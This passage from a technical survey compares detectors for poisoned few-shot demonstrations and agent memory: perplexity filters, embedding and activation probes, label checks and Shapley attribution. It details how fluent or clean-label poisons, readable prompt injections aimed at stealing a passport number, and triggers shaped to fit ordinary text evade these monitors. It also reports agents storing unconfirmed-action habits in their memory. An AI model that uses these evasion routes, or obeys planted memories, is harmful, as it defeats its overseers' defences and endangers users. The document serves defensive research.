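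Scoring the reviews separately works better for detecting a single large change. Suppose one of a prompt's five reviews has an added suffix and the operator again accepts false alarms on 5% of clean prompts. Averaging flags the prompt about 22% of the time, while checking each review against a stricter threshold flags it about 38% of the time. A monitor could run both checks, but this would raise more false alarms. When an attacker has altered only a tenth of the pool, most affected prompts contain a single altered example, so averaging would rarely help against synonym swaps.

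### Deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tries to find and remove the word that raised the score, rather than flag the whole demonstration. Qi and colleagues developed it for backdoors planted in training, where the aim is to remove the trigger from a query before the model reads it.

ONION deletes each word in turn and recomputes the perplexity. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) writes it, the suspicion score of word i is

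fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. A high score means that the text reads more naturally without the word.

Suppose an attacker uses the meaningless token "cf" as a trigger and writes "The ending had our whole row in cf tears." The full sentence might have a perplexity of 900 (all numbers here are invented). Deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity to 150, so "cf" gets a suspicion score of 750. Deleting "ending" raises it to 1,100, so "ending" gets a score of −200. ONION therefore removes "cf" and keeps "ending". *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the same calculation only for detection and treats a large change in perplexity as a sign that the whole text is poisoned.

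ONION suits triggers made of a single strange word. It works less well when the trigger is a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", because deleting one word leaves the rest of the trigger in place. Deleting "watched" leaves "I this 3D movie", which is worse English, so "watched" doesn't look suspicious. Deleting "3D" leaves a good sentence, so that word might score slightly above zero. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), ONION also struggles when the trigger is a sentence structure, because perplexity no longer reveals the trigger.

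ONION takes longer on long texts because it runs the scoring model once for each word, plus once for the original text. Five 20-word demonstrations therefore need 105 runs. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of about 1.5 seconds per text and found that ONION could not defend against attacks on long film reviews from IMDB.

### ONION against poisoned demonstrations

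Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, ran ONION against two attacks on demonstrations: ICLAttack, which uses a trigger phrase, and BadChain, which adds a false reasoning step. On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate of open models by only 3.47 percentage points. The results varied a great deal:

| Attack and task | Model | No defence | With ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack, film reviews | GPT-NEO-1.3B | 92.2% | 98.1% |
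| ICLAttack, film reviews | LLaMA2-7B | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| ICLAttack, film reviews | LLaMA3-8B | 47.6% | 60.1% |
| ICLAttack, news topics | GPT-NEO-1.3B | 94.8% | 46.5% |
| ICLAttack, news topics | GPT-NEO-2.7B | 97.0% | 61.2% |
| ICLAttack, forced refusals | GPT-J-6B | 32.0% | 47.5% |
| BadChain, arithmetic problems | LLaMA2-7B | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| BadChain, arithmetic problems | LLaMA3-8B | 98.3% | 95.6% |

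The two large drops on news topics were in small GPT-NEO models. On the same task, the attack became slightly more successful on GPT-J-6B and GPT-NEOX-20B. Ren and colleagues suggest that ONION misses phrases because it looks for single words that strongly affect perplexity, but they don't explain the increases. ONION may have caused them by deleting words that helped the model classify the text correctly while leaving the trigger in place. Clean accuracy on film reviews also fell in most of the open models, including a drop from 78.3% to 71.7% in GPT-NEO-1.3B.

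In the study, ICLAttack succeeded against GPT-4o on film reviews only 7.2% of the time without any defence, so there was little for ONION to prevent. The success rate with ONION was 5.9%.

These figures measure what the model did after ONION had deleted words, so they aren't detection rates. ONION could remove one word of a trigger and still leave enough for the attack to work. Removing that word would be enough for a monitor that only had to flag the demonstration.

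Zhou and colleagues tested ONION against GGI, the attack that appends words to demonstrations so that the model calls every review positive. On Vicuna-7b, GGI reduced accuracy on the negative reviews in SST-2 from 81.4% to 19.0%, and ONION raised it to 67.4%, recovering 78% of the loss. On LLaMA3.1-8b, GGI reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 8.2%, and with ONION it was 8.0%. Across four models and two collections of reviews, ONION recovered between 0% and 78% of the lost accuracy. GGI searches for different words for each model, so ONION may have done better on Vicuna because its words were stranger.

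Zhou and colleagues also compared perplexity across attacks and found that GGI's added words barely raised it, while character changes raised it a lot. In the ICLPoison results, however, added tokens had the highest perplexity on most collections. The results may differ because the attacks choose their words differently, and because ICLPoison's figures are averages over single poisoned examples, while Zhou and colleagues scored whole prompts, in which a few extra words make up a small part of the text.

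### Readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on emails with hidden instructions, using early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). Each hostile email was designed to make the assistant send the user's passport number to the attacker.

They created the emails with three automatic attacks. Beam Search looks for tokens that make the attack work, whether or not they make sense, and produces strings such as "inac Competitive thinks shipped UNT Youtube". Actor Critic and TAP produce instructions that a person could read. The filter's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless emails:

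| Attack | Text | Caught on Flash | Caught on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | unreadable | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | readable | 0% | 0% |

The readable attacks were also highly effective. With no defence, the best Actor Critic email got the passport number in about 98% of tests on each model.

Windows of 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false alarms in Google's data. Jain and colleagues had found that windows of 10 tokens worked best on average for strings of 5 to 20 tokens. The best window length probably depends on the length of the strange string, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

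The emails contained instructions, so the exact percentages may not hold for demonstrations. The gap between readable and unreadable text probably will, because the filter responds only to wording. ICLAttack's film sentence and MemoryGraft's invented successes are both readable and work without strange tokens.

### Perplexity checks on agent memory

AgentPoison plants cases in an agent's memory and uses a trigger in the query to retrieve them. Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against AgentPoison, BadChain and triggers from GCG, the search method that Jain and colleagues had used for jailbreaks. The table shows how often each attack achieved its final outcome. The figures without a filter are ranges across four combinations of language model and retrieval method.

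| Agent | Attack | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GCG | 37–43% | 4.6% |
| Driving | BadChain | 38–50% | 43.0% |
| Driving | AgentPoison | 55–60% | 47.2% |
| Question answering | GCG | 37–64% | 24.0% |
| Question answering | BadChain | 44–62% | 42.0% |
| Question answering | AgentPoison | 59–73% | 61.2% |

The filter stopped most GCG attacks on the driving agent but few AgentPoison attacks. AgentPoison chooses trigger words partly for how well they fit the surrounding text, and the perplexities of its queries overlapped almost completely with those of ordinary queries. Without that requirement, the average perplexity of its driving queries would have been 36.6 instead of 14.8. The poisoned cases in memory are ordinary queries with the same trigger added, so a filter on the memory would probably miss most of them too.

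A newer test looked at what agents write into their own memory. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, ran 350 conversations with each of four models in the agent OpenClaw. A fifth of the conversations were entirely routine and the rest included one planted message. In both kinds, the agent sometimes recorded risky habits for future sessions, such as acting first without asking for confirmation. A perplexity filter then scored each addition to the memory files:

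| Model | Risky edits flagged | Safe edits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7% | 6% |

On three of the four models, the filter flagged risky edits about as often as safe ones, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart. This was partly because the scoring model was simple, predicting each character from the few before it. A large language model would score the text better, but it probably wouldn't rate "execute first" as improbable English.

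These edits were standing preferences and rules, not demonstrations, and many did not come from an attacker. The filter would have the same difficulty with a planted case that recommends skipping a safety check, because the advice is what makes it dangerous.

### Fluent poison and unusual clean text

An attacker can get fluent poison by having a language model write it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) used GPT-4 to write part of each document it planted in a question-answering system. The planted documents did not have reliably higher perplexity than clean ones, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of the clean documents. (The paper names cl100k_base as its scoring model. That is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but gives them no probabilities, so it is unclear how the authors obtained the scores.)

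Poisoned text can be less fluent than the original and still fall within the normal range of perplexity. *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered documents in collections of about 50,000 and found that perplexity rose in every case. Most of the altered documents still scored below the 100 highest-scoring originals, and none scored above the highest. A filter that removed those 100 originals would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% and would miss most of the poison, though a lower threshold might catch more.

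A monitor that has the earlier version of a text could use the rise in perplexity. An increase in log-perplexity from 5 to 6.5 after an edit is more informative than a score of 6.5 alone, which many clean film reviews reach. Stores that keep old versions, as LangChain's example sets do, make this comparison possible. It doesn't help with examples that are new to the store, and honest edits can also raise perplexity.

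Clean text can also be flagged by mistake when it differs from the text used to train the scoring model or set the threshold. In the ICLPoison data, news had lower log-perplexity than film reviews, but that doesn't make news more trustworthy. A threshold of 3.04 was sensible for news but would flag about 98% of clean film reviews. The film-review threshold of 7.39 would miss practically all of the poisoned news.

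Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can also score high without any attack. A scoring model better matched to the text can help. When *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applied ONION to computer programs, it replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same design but was trained on source code. Choosing a matching model is easy when every example is a program, but harder for an agent's memory, which may hold code, emails and medical queries. AgentPoison's queries averaged a perplexity of 15 for the driving agent and 505 for the health-records agent.

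An operator can set a separate threshold for each kind of text, using clean examples of that kind. The cinema website could do this easily for ordinary English reviews, since it has thousands. This would be harder for the review from Glasgow, because a handful of other reviews in Scots would be too few to show how much their scores normally vary.

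## Detecting unusual embeddings and activations

A demonstration can be fluent and still be unusual in its meaning or in how a model processes it. For example, a well-written recipe in a prompt full of film reviews has ordinary perplexity but doesn't belong there. A detector measures this difference by turning each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and comparing it with the vectors of other texts.

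### Turning a text into a vector

The vector can come from a separate embedding model, which converts a whole text into one vector, often of about a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Many agents already use such a model to find stored cases that resemble a query. An embedding model can also run alongside a rented model, because it needs no access to that model's internals.

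The vector can also come from the activations of the model that answers the query. This model computes a vector for every token at every layer. Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces nearly ten million numbers. A detector has to use a small part of them, and whether it works can depend on which token and layer it uses.

Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it. The activation vector at the end of the third demonstration can therefore reflect all of the first three, so a poisoned second demonstration can shift the vector of a clean third one. The vector at the prompt's last token can reflect the whole prompt, so an unusual value there doesn't show which demonstration caused it. A monitor could instead run the model on each demonstration separately, which gives each one its own score but misses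 any effect that depends on the other demonstrations.

Averaging over all tokens is another option, but it can dilute a small change, as it does with perplexity. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared averaging with using the last token in a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections. On text, averaging gave false-alarm rates above 80% with both models tested. On images, it did slightly better than the last token with one of the models.

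The best layers also vary by model. For text, SALLIE worked best with the first half of the layers in Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, but with the second half in SmolVLM2. A defender who changes models has to choose the layers again.

### Measuring distance from normal

Suppose each film review has two scores, one for its length and one for how much of the plot it describes, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Long reviews usually describe more of the plot, so the scores have a correlation of 0.9. A review at (1, 1) is long and describes much of the plot, while one at (1, −1) is long but describes very little of it. Both are an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the mean, but only the second is unusual.

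Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the vector of the text under test, μ is the mean of the clean vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example, Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so the two distances are:

- for (1, 1): √( (1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1) / 0.19 ) = √1.05 ≈ 1.03
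- for (1, −1): √( (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) / 0.19 ) = √20 ≈ 4.47

If clean reviews follow a normal distribution, about 59% of them lie farther out than (1, 1), but only about one in 22,000 lies farther out than (1, −1).

Real embeddings have far more dimensions, which makes Σ hard to estimate. For 1,024 dimensions, Σ has about 525,000 distinct entries, and if there are fewer clean texts than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse. Many detectors therefore shrink the vectors first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This can discard the directions in which an unusual text stands out. Reducing the film reviews to one dimension would keep the direction from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the strange review at (1, −1) would land on the mean.

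Mahalanobis distance can also miss unusual texts in high dimensions, because clean texts rarely lie near their own mean. If each of 1,024 independent numbers has a variance of 1, the typical distance from the mean is about 32. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 harmless instructions, most of which lay in a thin shell around an almost empty centre. A text near the centre is therefore unusual, but it gets a low score.

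A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from a text to its closest clean examples, for instance to the fifth closest, rather than to the mean. This suits an agent's memory that holds both code and emails, since the mean of the two groups may lie between them, where there is no clean text.

The reference set has to be free of poisoned records. If a detector uses an agent's memory as its reference set, the five closest neighbours of a record planted by AgentPoison may all be planted too, and the record will then look normal. Comparing records with a separate, vetted set avoids this.

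### Detectors fitted only on normal text

Trust The Typical (T3) learns what harmless prompts look like and flags prompts that differ. Ganguly and colleagues gave it about 40,000 ordinary prompts and no attacks. T3 embeds each prompt with three embedding models and draws a neighbourhood around every text, just large enough to hold its nearest neighbours. It then measures whether a new prompt falls inside the neighbourhoods of the reference texts, and vice versa. A statistical model fitted to the same measurements for harmless prompts then scores the new prompt.

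The tests covered toxic comments and harmful requests, including jailbreaks. The table compares T3 with plain Mahalanobis distance and plain nearest neighbours. This version of T3 uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. The last column shows the share of hostile texts that T3 catches when it flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Collection | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC | T3 AUROC | T3 detection rate |
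|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 98% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 83% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 83% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 55% |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 42% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 32% |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 12% |

The detection rates depend on reinterpreting the published error figures. The paper describes these as the false-alarm rate when T3 catches 95% of attacks, but they fit the share of attacks missed when 95% of harmless prompts pass. For example, in a test with 46 jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts, the reported error was 4.35%, which matches 2 missed jailbreaks out of 46 but no whole number of false alarms out of 250.

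T3 did much better than the plain distances, but its results varied widely. Mahalanobis distance was often worse than guessing. On MaliciousInstruct, it ranked a random attack as less suspicious than a random harmless prompt 78% of the time, probably because the attacks are short, plain questions that lie closer to the centre than the varied harmless prompts. But in another comparison in the same paper, with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.733 for ordinary distance. How well the method works seems to depend heavily on which clean texts the defender compares against.

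T3 also benefits from testing many attacks together, because the neighbourhood around a new prompt depends on the other texts in the same test. When Ganguly and colleagues left out the measurements that use this neighbourhood, detection at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from at least 98% to between 65% and 79% on four collections. A few-shot prompt might have one poisoned demonstration among four clean ones, with no large group of similar attacks to compare it with. The lower range is probably a better guide to T3's performance there.

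The tests provide less evidence about harmless text that is unfamiliar. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that broke rules about code, but the harmless prompts were general, so the difference in topic may explain part of the result. In another test, the reference set held only mathematics, and nearly all the detectors easily separated it from questions about philosophy, literature and cooking. Those questions, like the review from Glasgow, are unfamiliar but harmless.

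No detector did significantly better than chance when hostile and harmless texts were nearly identical. Ganguly and colleagues tested the detectors on pairs of chatbot replies in which people had preferred one reply to the other. Some pairs differed by only a word or phrase, and the preferred replies often contained profanity themselves.

Collecting enough clean examples should be less of an obstacle. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000 of them, and the cinema website has several thousand reviews.

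### Detectors that also learn from attacks

A defender who has examples of attacks can use them to decide which differences matter. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, using about 19,000 prompts of under 100 characters. They also used 17,176 jailbreaks to train it to distinguish unfamiliar attacks from ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard averages a prompt's activations in the second-to-last layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the means for safe and unsafe prompts. If both distances exceed a threshold, it flags the prompt as a new kind of input.

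The test set had 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. AdaptiveGuard caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, which implies about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should have given a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The observed rate was more than three times that, even though the new ordinary prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

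Many of these jailbreaks were easy to tell from ordinary English. Some were in Zulu, code, or cipher, and others used long role-playing templates, whereas the training prompts were all short. The test had no harmless prompts in Zulu or in code, so it can't show whether AdaptiveGuard recognizes attacks or just unfamiliar formats.

SALLIE uses labelled attacks more directly, by comparing each new input with a reference set of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 hostile inputs, both text and images. At each layer, it finds the nearest neighbours of the last token's activations and computes the share that are hostile. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. If four of the five nearest neighbours are hostile at one layer and two of five at another, the average is 0.6.

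Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's thresholds so that at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set would be flagged. They did the same for several earlier detectors, including a perplexity filter. The results on new text were very different:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed jailbreaks | Missed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE with Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 32% |
| SALLIE with Gemma-3 | 6% | 20% | 25% |
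| HiddenDetect | 2% | 17% | 70% |
| RCS-KCD with Phi-3.5 | 32% | 17% | 0% |
| PIShield | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| EEG-Defender | 77% | 82% | 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 33% | 99% | 67% |

All of these detectors except the perplexity filter use activations. PIShield flagged every harmless text in the test, so its low miss rates are not evidence that it works. Even SALLIE's false-alarm rate on Gemma-3 was about 60 times the validation limit, and most of those errors came from two sources of harmless text.

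Even a large collection of attacks didn't guarantee that SALLIE would recognize a new one either. The researchers tested it on 140 attacks from a benchmark called Astra, whose hostile text they had turned into images. SALLIE missed all of them with Gemma-3 but caught all of them with Phi-3.5.

### Probes for planted memories

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, trained probes to detect an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides text in a document or web page that a user later gives to an assistant. The text makes the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand of drink, and the memory influences a later conversation.

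The study paired documents from 15 sources, including news, court filings and code, with 700 attacker goals. When the goal was to change what the assistant said or believed about the user, and the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the goal was to make an agent take an action, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. In later sessions, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. When the user asked about a related subject, it retrieved at least 90% of the planted memories, and the assistants used 42% to 89% of those, depending on the model and the type of goal.

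Pulipaka and colleagues trained the probes on six open models, using only 125 documents. Each document appeared once without an attack, once with an attack at the end, and once with an attack at a random position. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the user's question. The question came after the document, so these activations could reflect anything in the document.

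The simplest probe used ridge logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty on large weights reduces the risk of fitting quirks of the training data, which matters when there are thousands of numbers and only 125 documents. These are the AUROCs for the best single layer and for four layers combined:

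| Model | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Combining layers helped on every model except Qwen-3.6-35B. The best probe of any type had an AUROC above 0.95 on five models and just under 0.95 on Gemma-4-E2B. Middle and late layers generally worked best. Probes trained on attacks at the end of a document did almost as well when the attack was elsewhere.

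If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 75% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only half at a 1% rate.

The probes separated GPT-OSS-20B's clean and poisoned inputs almost perfectly, even though that model never stored a false memory in the tests of its attention. They were therefore detecting that the hostile text was present, whether or not it worked, which is useful for a monitor that has to act early. But the hostile text was a request to save something, and the clean documents had no such request added, so the probes may have learned to recognize requests.

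A probe trained on one model doesn't work directly on another. Pulipaka and colleagues projected each model's activations onto its main directions of variation, and found that probes transferred between models did no better than chance. When they rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, the transferred probes' AUROC was mostly between 0.74 and 0.85, close to the 0.77 to 0.88 of comparable probes trained on the target model. A defender who replaces a model could perhaps reuse some of the old probe, but would need to run the same texts through both models to find the rotation.

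A system can respond to a probe's alarm without blocking the input. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains a probe to detect when an agent has read hostile instructions. When the probe raises an alarm, the system adds a passage to the start of the model's reasoning. A false alarm then does less harm than it would if the system deleted the input.

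### What should carry over to demonstrations

These studies tested detectors on jailbreaks, toxic comments and documents with hidden instructions, not on demonstrations. No one seems to have published a test of an embedding or activation detector on the poisoned few-shot prompts of ICLPoison, ICLAttack, GGI or BadChain, although MEMSAD is a detector for poisoned records in agent memory. In 2025, Ren and colleagues presented ICLShield as the first defence against backdoors in demonstrations. It weakens the attack's influence rather than flagging examples.

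The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that traditional defences may struggle with these attacks because the model's weights don't change. This is a good reason to doubt defences that inspect the weights, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that reads activations, which change with every prompt.

ICLPoison should be the easiest of these attacks to detect this way, because it works by shifting activations. He and colleagues first added random noise to the activations at the last token of clean prompts. Accuracy fell, and it fell more when they added noise to every layer than to just one. They therefore designed the attack to search for edits that maximize the smallest shift across layers. As a result, a monitor might detect the change at almost any layer.

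Detection depends on how this shift compares with the ordinary differences between clean prompts, which nobody seems to have measured. In the film-review example, two shifts of the same size, 1.41, score 1.03 and 4.47 because their directions differ. If ICLPoison moves activations along directions where clean prompts often differ, Mahalanobis distance will miss it.

A flag at the last token would also apply to the whole prompt. A monitor could find the altered demonstration by removing each one in turn and checking whether the activations return to normal. This takes five more runs for a five-example prompt and may not work if several demonstrations are poisoned.

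ICLAttack should be much harder to detect. A correctly labelled negative review with "I watched this 3D movie" added still reads as a negative film review, so its embedding will probably stay among those of other negative reviews. T3's failure on nearly identical chatbot replies also suggests that detection will be hard. The model's activations may not reveal the attack either when the query lacks the trigger, because the model then answers as accurately as with clean demonstrations.

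The signal might appear once a query contains the trigger. *RevPRAG* (2024), a detector for poisoned documents in question answering, is based on the idea that a model's activations differ when it gives a poisoned answer. In plots of activations from Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, poisoned answers were visibly separated from correct ones. Jiao and colleagues studied a case closer to this one and found that a corrupted demonstration leaves both the correct and the incorrect rule visible in the middle layers. But their corrupted example contradicted the others, while ICLAttack's examples all agree. A model that wrongly calls a positive review negative might have much the same activations as one that correctly calls a negative review negative.

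A defender could also train a probe on poisoned demonstrations, since the attacks are public and anyone can generate examples. The sleeper memory study suggests that a few hundred prompts might be enough for one attack. But the probe might learn to recognize 3D films and miss a different trigger, much as SALLIE missed Astra with Gemma-3. To guard against this, the defender would need to train on many triggers, test on others left out of training, and include honest reviews of 3D films among the clean examples.

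An attacker who plants false successes in an agent's memory without a trigger, as in MemoryGraft, has to make them resemble ordinary tasks so that they are retrieved for common queries. This resemblance also makes them harder for an embedding detector to find. AgentPoison uses a trigger that moves its planted cases into a separate region of the embedding space, so a nearest-neighbour check against vetted records has a better chance of finding them, unless the attacker designs the trigger to evade that check.

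## Detecting wrong labels and undue influence

A demonstration can have the wrong label even when its wording and embedding are ordinary. A monitor can look for such demonstrations by checking whether the label fits the input, or by measuring how much the demonstration changes the model's answers.

### Asking a model about the label

The simplest check shows a model the input alone and asks how probable the given label is. The score for a demonstration with input xᵢ and label yᵢ is

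s(i) = −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Suppose a model assigns "Flat jokes and a plot full of holes" a 0.9 probability of being negative and a 0.1 probability of being positive. The score is 0.11 if the label is "negative" and 2.30 if it is "positive". The same wrong label raised the log-perplexity of a whole demonstration by only 0.18.

The monitor should score each demonstration separately from the rest of the prompt. Otherwise, if most of the other demonstrations also have flipped labels, the model may treat reversing the sentiment as the task and assign the wrong label a high probability. However, scoring a demonstration alone works only if the model learned what the labels mean in training. Its training data would contain little about a company's private codes for support tickets, so many clean examples would score badly.

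A model can mislabel clean examples even when the labels are familiar. In *PKAD*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) used Gemma-7b, a small open model, to label the clean examples in six collections. Its labels were correct 83% of the time on film reviews, 61% on news topics and 44% on financial news.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 film reviews have the wrong label, and a monitor flags every label that differs from a model's prediction. If the model is right 83% of the time, the monitor will catch about 17 of the 20 wrong labels but also flag about 168 clean reviews. In the ICLPoison tests, GPT-4 was right about 95% of the time on clean film reviews. At that accuracy, the monitor would catch 19 wrong labels and flag 48 clean reviews.

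PKAD gets better results by using the model's activations instead of its answers. For each layer, it averages the activations of all examples that share a label, then picks the layer where these averages are farthest apart. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from each example to each average and computes

m = (distance to its own label's average) − (distance to the nearest label's average)

If the average for an example's own label is the nearest, m is zero. A large m suggests a wrong label. On clean examples, the nearest average had the right label 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the collection.

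PKAD then treats the examples with the largest m as probable poison and those with an m of zero as clean. It fits a boundary between the two groups, uses it to classify the whole collection, and repeats both steps until the list of suspected examples stops changing. Later rounds can find poisoned examples with a small m, because examples with the same trigger have similar activations.

The tests used training sets in which 2% of the examples had both a trigger and the attacker's label. PKAD's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 79% to 100% across the six collections and four kinds of trigger. The poison was in training data rather than prompts, but the cinema website could run the same check on its pool of several thousand reviews. A single prompt with five demonstrations has too few examples to estimate the averages.

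### Dropping or correcting suspicious labels

Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested ways to check demonstration labels. They randomly flipped up to half of the labels in a pool and retrieved ten demonstrations for each query. A small classifier, trained on a clean sample a tenth the size of the training set, judged each label, and one method dropped any demonstration whose label received a confidence score below 0.3. Another method, rectification, used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to read all ten demonstrations together and generate corrected labels.

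The table shows the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing:

| Wrong labels in the pool | No check | Suspicious examples dropped | Labels rectified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.3% | 44.6% | 71.1% |
| 10% | 65.4% | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| 30% | 61.0% | 35.5% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.4% |

When the pool was clean, dropping examples with the filter left the model less accurate than it was with half the labels wrong and no filter. Kang and colleagues blame the imperfect classifier. On film reviews with five ratings from "terrible" to "great", though, dropping examples lowered accuracy by about one point when the pool was clean and raised it by more than six when half the labels were wrong.

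Rectification worked much better, but it would make a poor detector. When 10% of the labels on the five-rating film reviews were wrong, only 67% were right after rectification. Rectification must therefore have changed at least a quarter of the correct labels. Many of these changes may have been between neighbouring ratings, such as "good" and "great", which would do little harm in a prompt. But a monitor that treated every change as a sign of an attack would have a false-alarm rate of at least 25%.

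### Why clean-label poisoning passes

ICLAttack's poisoned reviews keep their correct labels, so any competent model will rate those labels as probable. The attacker can choose the most obviously negative reviews, which will get lower suspicion scores than most clean reviews.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave clean-label attacks to future work. PKAD's later rounds might group reviews that share a trigger, but only after the mismatch score has flagged the first suspicious reviews.

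Planted successes in agent memory raise a different problem because the output is a series of steps, and there are usually many good ways to do a task. A model may give a low probability to an honest record because it would have done the task differently, while an unsafe shortcut may look like a common way to save time.

### Removing one example at a time

A monitor can instead ask what a demonstration does to the model's answers, whether or not its label is right. Let v(S) be the probability that the model gives a particular output when the prompt contains the demonstrations S. The leave-one-out score of demonstration i is

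LOO(i) = v(S) − v(S without i)

A high score means that the output depends on the demonstration, which may be good. For example, if only one demonstration is sarcastic, it may strongly influence the output for a sarcastic query because it is the most useful example.

The score also depends on the query and on which output the monitor measures. Removing one of ICLAttack's poisoned reviews may barely change the output when the query has no trigger. Influence is therefore harder to use before an attack has succeeded, because the defender doesn't yet know which query or output to test.

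Even with the right query, two similar poisoned examples can hide each other. Suppose A and B both push the model towards the attacker's output:

| Poisoned examples in the prompt | Probability of the attacker's output |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.88 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, so A's leave-one-out score is 0.02, and B's is the same. Both look harmless, although together they raise the probability by 0.80.

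### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, fixes this by averaging each example's contribution over every order in which the examples can be added. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.88, a contribution of 0.78, and B then adds 0.02. If B comes first, B contributes 0.78 and A adds 0.02. Each example's average is (0.78 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.40, and the two averages add up to the full increase of 0.80.

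The Shapley value also works when examples have an effect only in combination. Suppose the probability is 0.90 with both examples, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Testing each example on its own would show an increase of only 0.02, but each example's Shapley value is again 0.40.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Five demonstrations have 32 possible subsets, which is manageable, but 20 have about a million, so in practice defenders estimate the values from a random sample of orderings.

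Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, compared these methods on poisoned documents in question answering. They planted five documents for each question, each of which could usually cause the wrong answer by itself. The system retrieved 50 documents, and each method had to name the five most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of named documents that were really planted, using Llama-3.1-8B:

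| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 19–33 seconds |
| Shapley, estimated | 82% | 75% | 71% | 108–152 seconds |
| Each document on its own | 87% | 77% | 75% | about 2 seconds |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 78% | 96–144 seconds |

If all five planted documents were among the 50, random guessing would score 10%. TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of documents first and discarding those with little influence. Testing each document on its own was far quicker and did nearly as well, because one planted document was usually enough. Individual testing might do worse on ICLAttack, where a model may need several reviews to learn the connection between 3D films and the negative label.

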